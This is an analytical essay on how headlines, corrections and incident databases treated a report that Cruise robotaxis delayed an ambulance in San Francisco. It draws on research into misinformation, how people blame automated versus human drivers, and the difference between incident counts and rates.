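Even people who read a whole article can come away with the wrong impression if its headline stresses a minor point. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested this with students at the University of Western Australia in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and half saw "Number of Burglaries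 Going Up", both of which were true. The 51 students then took a memory test, and those given misleading headlines scored 46%, compared with 58% for the others, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*.

The students still drew sensible conclusions from the factual articles. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), the mismatch was blatant enough for them to notice and allow for it. The pattern was reversed for opinion pieces, where the headline had no effect on memory but swayed readers' conclusions. In an example described by Big Think, a fictional member of a citizens' association argued against major health organisations about fluoride in drinking water. Readers of the same article leaned towards whichever side the headline favoured.

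In a second experiment, 47 more students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of one person involved. When the headline was about the culprit, the students rated a photographed victim less favourably. Ecker and colleagues think a headline steers how people interpret everything after it, and that readers then struggle to update their memory.

The New York Times article on the ambulance resembled the burglary article. Its headline was about the blocking, and the figure of about 90 seconds came in the fifth paragraph. If the Australian result applies here, people who read that far would still have remembered that the ambulance was blocked better than how briefly it waited. But the Australian samples were small, and the students took the test soon after reading.

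Changing only a headline's tone seems to matter less. Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026), in *Framing the News*, gave American students articles about censorship with the same facts but with headlines that either matched the text's tone or clashed with it. Among 143 students at one university, a clash improved comprehension when the headline was positive, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Among 191 students recruited online, a clash made no difference. This was a weak test, since only about a quarter of the first group rated the headline's tone as the researchers intended. The result also doesn't contradict the Australian study, in which the headlines presented different facts.

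### Sharing without reading

Many people share stories without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. People shared about 75% of the forwarded links without clicking on them first, and did so more often with political content than neutral content. Penn State, whose researchers led the study, acknowledged that the data came only from Facebook but expected a similar pattern on other platforms.

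The figure describes only people who shared links, not everyone who saw them, and some of them may have read the same news elsewhere. Still, it is a problem for corrections because a corrected headline doesn't necessarily replace the old one in posts people have already shared.

A slightly misleading headline can do more damage than an outright lie if many more people see it. Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* describes research by Jennifer Allen, who found that slightly misleading or provocative headlines from mainstream outlets slowed Covid vaccination in the United States more than fake news did.

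### How much a correction repairs

False claims tend to keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes a common experiment in which people read a story containing a false claim, then read a second text that retracts it, and then answer questions about what happened. The effect is present if their answers still draw on the false claim.

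On average, a false claim keeps some influence after it is corrected, but that influence can be small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, which was barely statistically significant. A correlation of zero would mean that corrections had completely removed the false claim's influence.

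In the abstract of their 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science "were, on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result came from averaging two different things.

Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 40 out of 100 before they see any evidence, 80 after reading a false report and 60 after a correction. The correction removed 20 points of the false report's effect, and 20 remain. Counting the removed points as positive and the remaining points as negative gives an average of zero, as if the correction had done nothing. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect.

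Simmons separated the two measures and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39, both in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Chan and Albarracin's *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) reports a correction effect of 0.39 from a slightly different statistical model. If beliefs follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who saw no correction would believe the claim more strongly than the average person who saw one. If the correction had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

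Chan and Albarracin defended the combined figure as a measure of whether the correction or the false claim had the stronger effect. They also pointed out that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and that researchers seem to avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail. The true benefit may therefore be smaller than 0.39. Simmons advised against quoting any of the averages, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. The averages are useful here mainly for their direction. Everyone in the dispute agrees that corrections help but that part of the false belief survives.

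The abstract of the 2023 analysis may itself have worked like a misleading headline. Butler and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and found that 35% cited the analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and counted only six, or about 12%.

Even a successful correction may not last. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments that followed 6,983 people over time. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the change largely faded within two weeks. Short reminders made it last significantly longer. If the 12 September announcement followed that pattern, much of its benefit would have faded by the end of the month unless someone repeated it.

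### Why the Cruise case is harder to correct

One explanation of the continued influence effect is that people build a mental picture of an event and a retraction updates only part of it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports support for this from an experiment in which 435 people read an invented news report and a retraction from sources of high or low credibility. After the city's announcement, readers could easily replace the car that had hit Davis with the bus. The announcement gave them nothing to replace the stationary robotaxi in front of the ambulance.

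Some features of the announcement should have helped. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent and come from the source of the original claim, and the fire department was one of the two agencies behind the statement. People may also be able to set aside a withdrawn accusation against an individual. In *Did he or didn't he?*, false accusations badly damaged impressions of a person in three experiments, but after a retraction only one showed lasting damage, and it was small. It is unknown whether the same is true for a company.

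In most experiments, the story also states the false cause outright, as *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) pointed out. Many of the Cruise headlines only implied a false cause, with wording such as "dies after", so there was no false sentence to retract.

The experiments differ more basically from the San Francisco case because they use claims known to be false, so any belief that survives a correction counts as an error. In San Francisco, it was still right to believe in October that a robotaxi had probably delayed the ambulance, but not that it had killed the patient. A good correction had to separate these two beliefs, which most of the experiments don't require.

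Nobody appears to have measured what readers of the Cruise headlines believed before or after 12 September. A correction's reach matters as much as its persuasiveness. For example, if one in four people who saw the accusation also saw the correction, and it halved their mistaken belief, only an eighth of the total mistaken belief would disappear, and some of that would return within two weeks.

### Coverage before and after 12 September

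The OECD page lists 37 items about the ambulance dispute from before the city's announcement and four from after it, which gives some idea of how far the correction spread. The later four came from SFist, the television station KRON4, Gizmodo and a press release service called USANews.

SFist and KRON4 are the only outlets on the list that ran both the accusation and the correction. The list includes stories about the dispute from The New York Times, CNBC, the Guardian, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, but none from them about the bus. The earlier coverage included stories in French and Spanish, such as the one in Mexico's El Universal, but all four correcting items are in English.

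The ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance. The list omits Friedman's article and the San Francisco Standard article that Gizmodo credits with reporting, after the announcement, who Davis was and how he fell. The page also has no audience figures, and a single story in a national newspaper may reach more people than dozens of rewrites. But nearly all the large outlets on the list are on the accusation side, so counting readers could widen the gap.

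Some of the original stories stayed online without the new information. In December 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *Driverless taxis blocked ambulance transporting patient* still said that a car had struck the man, and Popular Science still had its original headline. Neither database records a correction to the original stories in The New York Times, Forbes or the Standard, but they weren't designed to track later edits.

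Outlets sometimes edit headlines without saying so. The web address of SFist's correcting article refers to an incident "the SFFD blamed" on Cruise, but the headline the OECD recorded has "Paramedics Blamed". A web address usually preserves the first version of a headline, so SFist probably noticed that it had named the wrong accuser and fixed it. The change made the headline more accurate, but people who had read the first version wouldn't know about it.

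### How accurate the corrections were

The four correcting headlines varied as much as the accusing ones had. KRON4 wrote "San Francisco pedestrian was struck by Muni bus, officials confirm". That headline is accurate and attributes the claim, but it doesn't mention Cruise, so a reader who remembered a story about robotaxis and an ambulance might not realise it was about the same case. USANews wrote that "a man's death was not the fault of robotaxis" and presented this as the firefighters' own correction, but the fire department's part in the joint statement does not support that.

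SFist had the most careful article. It said the robotaxis had "allegedly briefly" kept the ambulance from leaving, attributed the complaint to paramedics, and reported the bus without treating it as an answer to that complaint. But it also linked to its own 1 September story, whose headline still described the cars as "Contributing to Victim's Death".

Gizmodo reported that city officials had said Cruise was "specifically not at fault" for the death. Further down, it quoted their written statement that the fire chief "has not attributed" the death to Cruise. The article was meant to correct the accusation, but it also says that the cars had obstructed an emergency vehicle "with fatal results", which repeats the accusation in stronger terms than the paramedic had used.

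An earlier version of the Gizmodo article, kept by the AI Incident Database, says this obstruction "seemed to confirm worst suspicions". The current version adds "at the time", which makes it clearer that the writer is describing a past impression. Gizmodo's update note doesn't mention this change, only its mistake about a leaked document.

Friedman wrote that the joint statement had made clear the incident "had nothing to do with" the Cruise cars, then quoted the passage about the fire chief, which doesn't support that claim. In both articles, the evidence against the overstatement appears within a few paragraphs of it. Readers who trust the summary and skim the quotation would miss that evidence, as many readers of the original stories missed the mention of the 90 seconds.

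### One death in two databases

Both major catalogues of AI incidents include the case, and their versions contradict each other.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | Editors, with some labels added by software | Software |
| Articles used | 2 | 58, of which 41 are about the ambulance dispute |
| Title | Cruise was "Initially Blamed"; later reports "Clear Cruise of Fault" | The robotaxis blocked an ambulance, "Contributing to Pedestrian Death" |
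| The bus | In the description | Not in the title or summary |
| Harm recorded | Alleged harm to emergency services and the "ambulance patient" | Death |
| Main error | Says officials found that the delay did not contribute | States as fact that the cars contributed |

The AI Incident Database relies on The New York Times for the accusation and on Gizmodo for the correction, which may explain the error in its editors' note. Gizmodo changed the city's "has not attributed" to "specifically not at fault", and the editors then wrote that officials had said the delay "did not contribute". Retellings had also strengthened the paramedic's complaint, but these later changes favoured Cruise.

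The entry is also inconsistent. Its text describes the bus as "the actual cause" of the death, but its list of those involved still includes Cruise's system as allegedly harming the patient. A label added by software identifies the AI as the main cause of the risk. Readers of the page will think Cruise was cleared, but anyone who downloads and counts the labels may record a patient harmed by a robotaxi.

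Including the case was still reasonable. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and this case involved such an allegation. The editors also explained that they had kept the entry because it shows the difficulties between robotaxis and emergency services.

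### Why the OECD page did not change

The OECD monitor's software sorts each news article into one of several categories. An "incident" means an AI system has caused harm, directly or indirectly, and a "hazard" means it plausibly could. "Complementary information" covers updates and background. The software writes a short explanation for each choice.

The software classified all 37 of the earlier articles about the dispute as incidents, including those whose headlines led with Cruise's denial. Its explanation for one TechSpot article was that the denial "does not negate the official report's findings". The "official report" was a paramedic's complaint, but the article attributed it to the fire department, so the software could not have identified the true source from the text.

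The software did better with the corrections. It classified the articles from SFist, Gizmodo and USANews as complementary information because they no longer supported the claim that the robotaxis had caused harm. It classified KRON4's as an incident because the cars might still have delayed the ambulance. The software was right about that possibility but wrong to treat it as established.

None of this changed the page's title, which in June 2026 still said that the cars had contributed to the death. The label "complementary information" applies only to the new article and means that it doesn't report a new harm. The label doesn't make the software recheck the earlier articles. The software classifies articles one at a time without comparing them, so it doesn't detect, as an editor would, that the Gizmodo story undermined the 37 before it.

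The software seems to have taken one early article, published by SFist on 1 September, as representative and kept its verdict as the overall one when other articles came in. The explanation at the top of the page, which covers the whole case, matches the explanation for the SFist article word for word. The page's title also resembles that article's headline, which ended "Contributing to Victim's Death".

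Using the majority label would not have helped, because only three articles were labelled as complementary, against the 37 earlier ones. Many of the 37 were copies or rewrites, and each was classified separately. The Scripps News headline counted four times, as though four newsrooms had investigated separately. A better system would read the articles together in date order, give little weight to repetition, and ask a person to review the case when a later article disputes the harm.

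The page's summary says that the fire department cited the obstruction as a contributing factor and that Cruise disputes this. The title leaves out both the attribution and the dispute, so it has the same fault as the headlines the monitor collected.

### What happens to the statistics

Errors like this one inflate a database's totals, because an entry is added when a new accusation appears but usually stays when the accusation weakens. Suppose a database lists 100 deaths linked to AI systems and later evidence undermines ten of them. If nobody removes or relabels those ten, the total is 11% too high. Collecting ten times as many cases the same way would not change that percentage.

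The bias may also differ between companies. Reporters followed Cruise closely in the summer of 2023, so even a delay of a minute or so became an international story. A similar delay caused by a delivery van would probably not have made the news, so a comparison based on such data would partly measure press attention. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database and warned that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. The aviation databases that inspired it rely on specialist investigators, while the AI Incident Database depends mainly on news reports. Few companies have supplied their own accounts, and only 48 of the 962 incidents had a report tagged as an official response.

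Richards and colleagues think the collection is more useful for studying how companies and the public react to alleged harms. Entry 563 suits that purpose well because it records both an accusation and an exaggerated acquittal. To count harms, an analyst would have to go back to the evidence and record a fatal bus collision and a probable delay of at most about 90 seconds, which nobody has proved contributed to the death. The case would then count as an obstructed ambulance, but not as a death caused by a self-driving car.

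## How wording and automation change whom people blame

Many of the headlines about the ambulance made the cars the subject of a verb such as "block" and mentioned that the cars drove themselves. Both choices could have affected whom readers blamed. Researchers have studied them separately, with some describing the same crash in different words and others changing only whether a person or a computer was driving.

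### One crash, three articles

In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three versions of a news article about a crash involving a pedestrian. The participants then divided up the blame, picked a suitable punishment for the driver and rated ways of making roads safer.

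One version copied the usual style of crash reports, which the researchers knew from reviewing 200 articles about crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. In *Research*, a summary published by Rutgers University, Hannigan (2021) describes the habits they found. Reporters often write that "a pedestrian was hit", which focuses on the pedestrian and leaves out the driver. They also call crashes "accidents" and describe cars hitting people as if the cars had acted alone.

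The second version of the crash story in Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020) made the driver the subject of the sentences, replaced "accident" with "crash" and avoided describing the car as acting on its own. A third, labeled "thematic", included crash statistics and a description of the road. Some edits were tiny, such as one that only added "by a car" to the statement that a pedestrian was hit and killed.

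People who read the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more than people who read the pedestrian-focused one. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists adapted from the paper, reports a 30% fall in blame for the victim. It's not clear whether this is a relative fall or a fall of 30 percentage points. If readers of the pedestrian-focused version gave the pedestrian 50 points of blame out of 100, a relative fall of 30% would leave 35, while a fall of 30 points would leave 20.

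The thematic version again shifted a little blame from the driver to "other" factors, as the researchers explained in Streetsblog USA's *Op-Ed* (2019). It also increased support for pedestrian infrastructure, enforcement and lower speeds, and reduced support for an educational campaign, which would rely on individuals behaving better.

Because the researchers assigned the articles at random, the differences in blame almost certainly came from the text. But the driver-focused version changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the grammar, the word "crash" or the mention of a driver mattered most. The thematic version also gave readers extra facts about the road's design and crash statistics, so they may have blamed the road because of those facts rather than the wording.

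The experiment also doesn't show which version gave readers the fairest view, because it measured how much blame shifted, not whether the resulting blame was fair. Goddard and colleagues prefer the driver-focused style for other reasons. They argue in Streetsblog USA that the usual style tends to blame the pedestrian before the investigation is finished, and that it's sensible to focus on whoever is able to cause the harm.

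Hannigan compares "a pedestrian was hit by a car" to "person hit by hammer", which no reporter would write about an assault, and adds that the car phrase has no place in crash reporting "until self-driving cars are available". They were available in San Francisco by August 2023. A headline writer who says a robotaxi blocked an ambulance isn't hiding a driver, because there was none, but can still hide the company by not mentioning Cruise.

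### The same crash with and without a driver

Researchers usually test whether people judge computers more harshly than human drivers by writing two versions of a short invented story, called a vignette. The events are identical, but a person drives in one version and the car drives itself in the other. Each participant normally sees only one kind of driver, so that nobody gives matching answers just to be consistent.

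In one study from *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, by Franklin and colleagues, 198 people read six stories in which a human or machine driver made a mistake and crashed. They blamed machines more than humans in both simple and complex situations. They also blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations, so they made some allowance for difficulty.

Experience in weighing evidence doesn't seem to remove the difference. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 sitting American trial judges. Those deciding liability assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver for the same accident, and those deciding compensation awarded more money for the same injury when a self-driving car had caused it.

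### Blame when the self-driving car was not at fault

In those experiments the car had done something wrong, or might have. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues studied accidents in which the self-driving car was not at fault, for example because another driver caused the crash. They report that people still held the company behind the car more liable than either a human driver or the maker of a human-driven car.

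Their explanation involves counterfactual thinking, which means imagining how events could have gone differently. It runs as follows:

- What stands out to people about the accident is that the person inside the self-driving car was not in control.
- They then imagine that person having more control.
- In the imagined version the person brakes or swerves in time, even though the real accident was somebody else's doing.
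- They conclude that the technology kept the person from acting in their own interest, and so hold the company liable.

People who distrusted self-driving cars were more likely to reason this way. The paper's abstract gives only the direction of these effects, so it can't be used to estimate how much extra liability a company might face.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the imagined driver is probably more alert than a real one. In many crashes a person at the wheel would have done no better. But the reasoning isn't foolish. *The AV Blame Game* (2022), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, points out that we expect drivers to make up for other people's mistakes where they can. Koopman argues that after any crash a company blames on someone else, it's essential to ask whether the company's car could have avoided it, even by doing something the rules of the road don't strictly require.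 People who imagine a better driver are asking roughly the same question, though they may answer it too confidently.

### What people expect a computer to be good at

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) found that people do not blame self-driving cars more than human drivers in every kind of accident, so a higher standard for computers does not fully explain whom they blame. In the study, 206 people in the UK read about six hazards, such as a child running out from between parked cars, each with three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. Half the participants were told that an experienced driver was in control, and half that it was an advanced computer system. Both were described as having "an impeccable safety record".

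On a scale from 0 to 10, participants blamed the computer more than a human driver in five of the six situations. The difference was modest, and who was driving accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings after the researchers set other factors aside (eta squared). The difference appeared after collisions but not after near misses.

In the sixth situation, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human to know that passengers who get off a bus may cross the road. A computer should react faster than a person to a sudden hazard, but people may not expect it to anticipate one.

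To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave another 200 people pairs of stories that differed in how much warning the driver had. In one pair, two pedestrians at the kerb were either quarrelling or chatting before one stepped into the road. Participants blamed the computer more when there was little warning and the human more when there was plenty. This supports the idea that blame depends on what people think each driver is good at, but the evidence is weak. The pattern accounted for only about 2% of the variation and just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

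People's prior trust in self-driving cars also had almost no relation to how they assigned blame. This seems to conflict with De Freitas and colleagues' finding about distrust, but the two teams asked different questions. People judge whether a computer is to blame for an ambiguous accident mostly by the details of the accident. Their general opinion of the technology can influence them more when they judge whether a company should pay for an accident its car didn't cause.

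### Breaking a rule to let an ambulance through

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the San Francisco case. Participants judged drivers who broke a traffic rule for a good reason, or refused to. In one of the nine stories, a car is queuing in a traffic jam when an ambulance beside it turns on its siren and lights, and the car can make room by crossing the center line.

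The other stories gave the driver different reasons to cross the line, including a pedestrian stepping out, a trailer coming loose and a slow cyclist. All participants lived in the UK and read an extract from its Highway Code on whether crossing was legal. The stories ended either well or badly, and participants also read what would have happened if the driver had chosen differently. In the first two experiments, a bad ending was a collision with minor injuries and a good one was a near miss.

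| What the driver did | Participants | Effect of who was driving on blame | Effect of the ending on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line, which is legal | 129 | More blame for the computer, but only in emergencies | 21% of the variation |
| Crossed double solid lines, which is illegal | 152 | More blame for the computer (3% of the variation) | 34% |
| Stayed in lane and braked or waited | 171 | More blame for the computer (4%) | 30% |

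The last row surprised the researchers. They had expected people to see computers as rule-followers, and so to blame a self-driving car less than a person for refusing to cross the double lines. Instead, participants blamed the self-driving car more than a person, whether it broke the rule or followed it.

Whether the story ended in a collision or a near miss affected blame far more than whether a computer or a human was driving. When the driver crossed the double lines, the average blame was 4.54 out of 10 for the computer and 3.86 for the human, a gap of 0.68. The gap between a collision and a near miss was 2.59. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a computer would give a higher rating than one who read about a human about 60% of the time. For a collision compared with a near miss, the figure is about 84%. Both figures would be 50% if there were no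 difference between the groups.

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the driver made the same choice either way and could not have known about the other vehicle that appeared later. Part of the gap may instead come from the wording, since people who read about a collision also read that things would have gone better if the driver had acted differently. The experiments can't separate the effect of that sentence from the effect of the crash.

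The researchers analysed the ambulance story only together with three others in which nobody had to react in a split second: the cyclist, a stopped tow truck and a bin that had blown into the road. Across these four stories, when crossing the line was legal, participants blamed the computer and the human about equally. This is the closest result in the research to a direct answer about cars and ambulances, but the car in the ambulance story moved out of the way, whereas the Cruise car didn't move.

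The contrast between the legal and the illegal manoeuvre also deserves little weight, because the overall gap between computer and human narrowly missed statistical significance in one experiment and narrowly reached it in the other, and the two experiments used different groups of people.

### When people blame the human instead

Some research seems to contradict this. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) asked people about cars that a human and a computer controlled together and that had killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the human more. One possible reason, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, is that the public doesn't yet see a computer as an agent that decides freely, and so tends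 to blame it less.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* states a similar result in its title. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai and colleagues found that people assign some responsibility even to the passengers of driverless cars and taxis, because they expect passengers to foresee that the car might do harm. The paper's Chinese version reports seven experiments with 2,668 people.

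Emergency crews may think the same way about themselves. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about an ambulance that needs no human driver. If it crashed on an ordinary trip, 21 would hold the crew on board mainly responsible, and only eight would choose the driving system or its manufacturer.

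These findings conflict less with the others than they appear to, because the experiments tested different situations. Awad and colleagues asked people to divide blame between two drivers of one car, while most of the other experiments compared a car driven entirely by a computer with one driven entirely by a person. Somebody can blame a human who was supposed to step in more than the computer beside them, and still blame a fully self-driving car more than a human driver who makes the same mistake. A person on board with a duty to act seems to receive much of the blame. The Cruise cars had nobody on board, so the experiments on fully self-driving cars are more relevant.

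Cruise had remote staff, but the headlines rarely mentioned them. A headline about an employee who failed to move the car in time might have shifted some blame from the technology to that employee.

Wording may explain at least one apparent conflict between studies. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver When Accidents Happen* describes a study of partly automated cars in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human, the reverse of what Awad and colleagues found for shared errors. But Zhang and colleagues noticed that the study's stories described the computer's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, while inattentiveness is a common human lapse. Because the kind of mistake changed along with who made it, the study can't show which one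 shifted the blame.

The evidence on serious accidents is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the computer more than the human only if there was a collision. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, which asked about blame across the whole road system, found that the severity of a crash did not change how blame differed between types of vehicle, though people blamed the government more for severe crashes.

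### When more blame is fair

Cruise had a greater responsibility than a driver who gets in the way for the first time, because a company can correct a fault in all its cars at once and Cruise had already had dozens of complaints about similar episodes. Blaming it more than a human driver who did the same thing is therefore not necessarily a bias.

In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman argues that the company shouldn't be the one to decide who was at fault, because it has data that the public can't see and a strong incentive to distort the answer. Cruise's refusal to release its August video was a fair reason not to take its word, though it doesn't show that the company was at fault.

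Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiments read that the computer's record was impeccable, though, so a poor record can't explain the results. They may have thought that a computer with such a record should have handled the situation, or that a fault in one car would recur in others. They may also have simply disliked the idea of a car without a driver. A single rating from 0 to 10 isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

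The judges' awards are harder to defend. A higher standard for companies could justify finding a self-driving car more at fault, but compensation is meant to make up for an injury, and a broken leg is the same injury whether a person or a computer was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich kept the injury and the defendant the same, so the larger awards look like bias.

A much bigger study in South Korea could help separate bias from a higher standard. Cho and colleagues registered their plan in advance, as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), and finished collecting data from 6,200 people in March 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 31 March, lists no results.

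Each participant watches animations of night-time collisions at intersections and judges six of 30 possible cases. For each case, they assign each side a percentage of the fault, then decide what the defendant should pay for pain and suffering on top of fixed economic losses of 30 million won (about $22,500). The defendant is either a human driver or a fully self-driving car. Some of the self-driving cars have an infrared camera that might have prevented the collision, and some are better than people at predicting and avoiding accidents.

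That last part of the design is the most useful. If people blame a self-driving car more only when it could have prevented the crash, they are judging it by its ability, but bias is the more likely explanation if they blame it more even when it had no better equipment than a person.

The researchers also tested whether legal language matters. They showed 4,200 participants a short video on either court procedure or how liability encourages safety, then asked them to act as judges. The other 2,000 saw no video and answered in everyday terms. The researchers recruited them separately and later, so the missing video or the different people, as well as the language, could explain a difference between the groups.

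In a pilot with 300 people, participants showed some sign of bias against self-driving cars when dividing fault but none when setting damages. The American judges were harsher on self-driving cars in both. This difference may not hold up, because the pilot was small and meant mainly to improve the materials.

### What this suggests about the ambulance headlines

None of these researchers tested the ambulance headlines, so applying their results to San Francisco involves some guesswork. The safest inference is that the subject of the sentence affected whom readers blamed. "2 driverless cars block ambulance" presents the cars as acting, much as the driver-focused article did with the driver. "Ambulance delayed in leaving fatal crash" would have been just as true to the crew's complaint and would probably have led readers to blame Cruise less. But it would also have left out the accused party,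 as crash reports often do with drivers.

The experiment on crash news supports naming everyone who may have played a part, rather than softening headlines. No headline mentioned the police car that was also in the way, and on 31 August nobody had yet reported the bus, so readers who wanted someone to blame had only the robotaxis.

Mentioning the death may have increased blame more than mentioning the technology did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a bad outcome raised blame several times as much as having a computer drive did, even though the driver's choice was the same. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's position was the same whether Sammy Davis lived or died, and the delay changed his chances of survival only slightly. His death was therefore very weak evidence of how badly the car had behaved, but readers who learned of it from a headline probably treated it as strong evidence.

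The effect of the word "driverless" is much less clear, because the two main explanations make opposite predictions. According to De Freitas and colleagues, readers would imagine a human driver who simply pulled over, and blame Cruise for not having one. If Zhang and colleagues' first paper is right, readers would have been harsher on a human driver who sat in front of an ambulance for six minutes, because the situation was slow and called for judgement and an understanding of gestures, which people expect humans to be better at. Zhang and colleagues' later experiment on drivers who stayed in lane favours De Freitas and colleagues' prediction, since participants blamed the computer more even when there was no emergency. However, making room would have been illegal in that experiment, and nobody has shown that it would have been illegal for the Cruise car.

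Reading a vignette also differs from scrolling through a news feed. The participants were paid to read complete stories, often with pictures, and could take every fact as true. A researcher then asked them how much blame each party deserved. Someone who glances at a headline sees a disputed claim from a source they may not notice, and may not think about blame at all. They may also have read about Cruise before, and much of that news was bad in the summer of 2023. These differences could make the effects of wording larger or smaller outside the laboratory.

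Researchers could test the effects of wording and automation on blame directly and fairly cheaply. They could show people the same short article about the ambulance under four headlines, combining "driverless taxi" or "taxi" with "patient dies after" or "delayed at fatal crash", then ask whom they blamed and what they thought had caused the death. If "driverless" increased blame under both wordings, readers would be judging the technology more harshly whatever they believed about the death. If it increased blame only with "dies after", editors could prevent most of the extra blame by not implying a cause that nobody had established.

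## Single incidents, patterns and rates

A headline about one incident can also give readers an idea of how often such incidents happen. "Driverless taxis block ambulance" could mean that this happened once, that it keeps happening, or that driverless cars do it more often than human drivers.

A video or a good witness can establish that something happened once. To show that it keeps happening, somebody has to collect similar incidents and check that they are separate events. A comparison with human drivers also needs a rate for each kind of driver. That rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities, counted the same way for both kinds. A pattern can be real even if one ambulance story turns out to be wrong, or if human drivers get in the way more often.

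### The argument from the total

Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told The New York Times that regardless of what had led to the victim's death, the "accumulative total" of incidents was more alarming. He said their common theme was that self-driving cars "are not ready for prime time". The fire department had by then counted more than 70 cases of the cars interfering with emergency crews.

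The first part of this argument is sound. Without the ambulance case, the department would still have had about 70 others. Even if half of those had proved as doubtful as this one, about 35 would have remained. The companies had also admitted that their remote staff made errors in some of the incidents they reviewed.

The conclusion is weaker. A running total can only go up, so it would have looked more alarming each month even if the cars had been improving. The fire chief's count also gave equal weight to very different events. According to SFGate (2023), it included cars that drove dangerously close to crews as well as cars that obstructed them or blocked fire stations. "Not ready for prime time" is also a judgement about how much interference a city should tolerate, which depends on the benefits the cars bring.

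### How the fire department counted

The department's figures came from its own crews. Spokesman Mariano Elias described the process in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). An officer writes an account and sends it to a deputy chief, who collects them and raises them with the companies.

This method misses incidents. A crew that loses ten seconds steering around a robotaxi has little reason to write it up, especially in a department as busy as San Francisco's, where one engine answered about 9,100 calls a year. Nicholson and colleagues also told regulators that the city knew of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars, "likely a fraction" of the real number. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their own counts of stops or interference, and the law required them to report only collisions.

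The method can also make the trend look worse than it is. On 7 August 2023 the fire chief had about 55 reports, or fewer than two a week since the start of the year. Less than four weeks later there were more than 70. If both totals cover the same year, the pace had more than doubled, to at least four a week. The totals don't show why. The cars may have been behaving worse, or more of them may have been getting in the way, although Cruise agreed on 18 August to halve its fleet. Crews may also have become more willing to write reports once the city was citing them in a legal challenge.

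Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, two members of Congress from the area, urged NHTSA in a letter of 19 September 2023 to collect data on blocked lanes, interference with emergency crews and cars that staff had to retrieve (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, 2023).

### Why 70 reports do not make a rate

The most useful rate would be the share of encounters with emergency crews in which a car gets in the way. Nobody has published the number of encounters, so the three numbers in the table are invented. The 1% of encounters in which human drivers are assumed to get in the way is also invented.

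| Encounters between robotaxis and crews | Reports of interference | Share of encounters | Compared with human drivers at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 70 | 2% | Twice as often |
| 7,000 | 70 | 1% | Equally often |
| 14,000 | 70 | 0.5% | Half as often |

The same 70 reports are consistent with all three rows. If crews wrote up only half of the real cases, every percentage in the third column would double. The figure for human drivers is also hard to find, because fire departments don't normally file a report on each driver who is slow to pull over.

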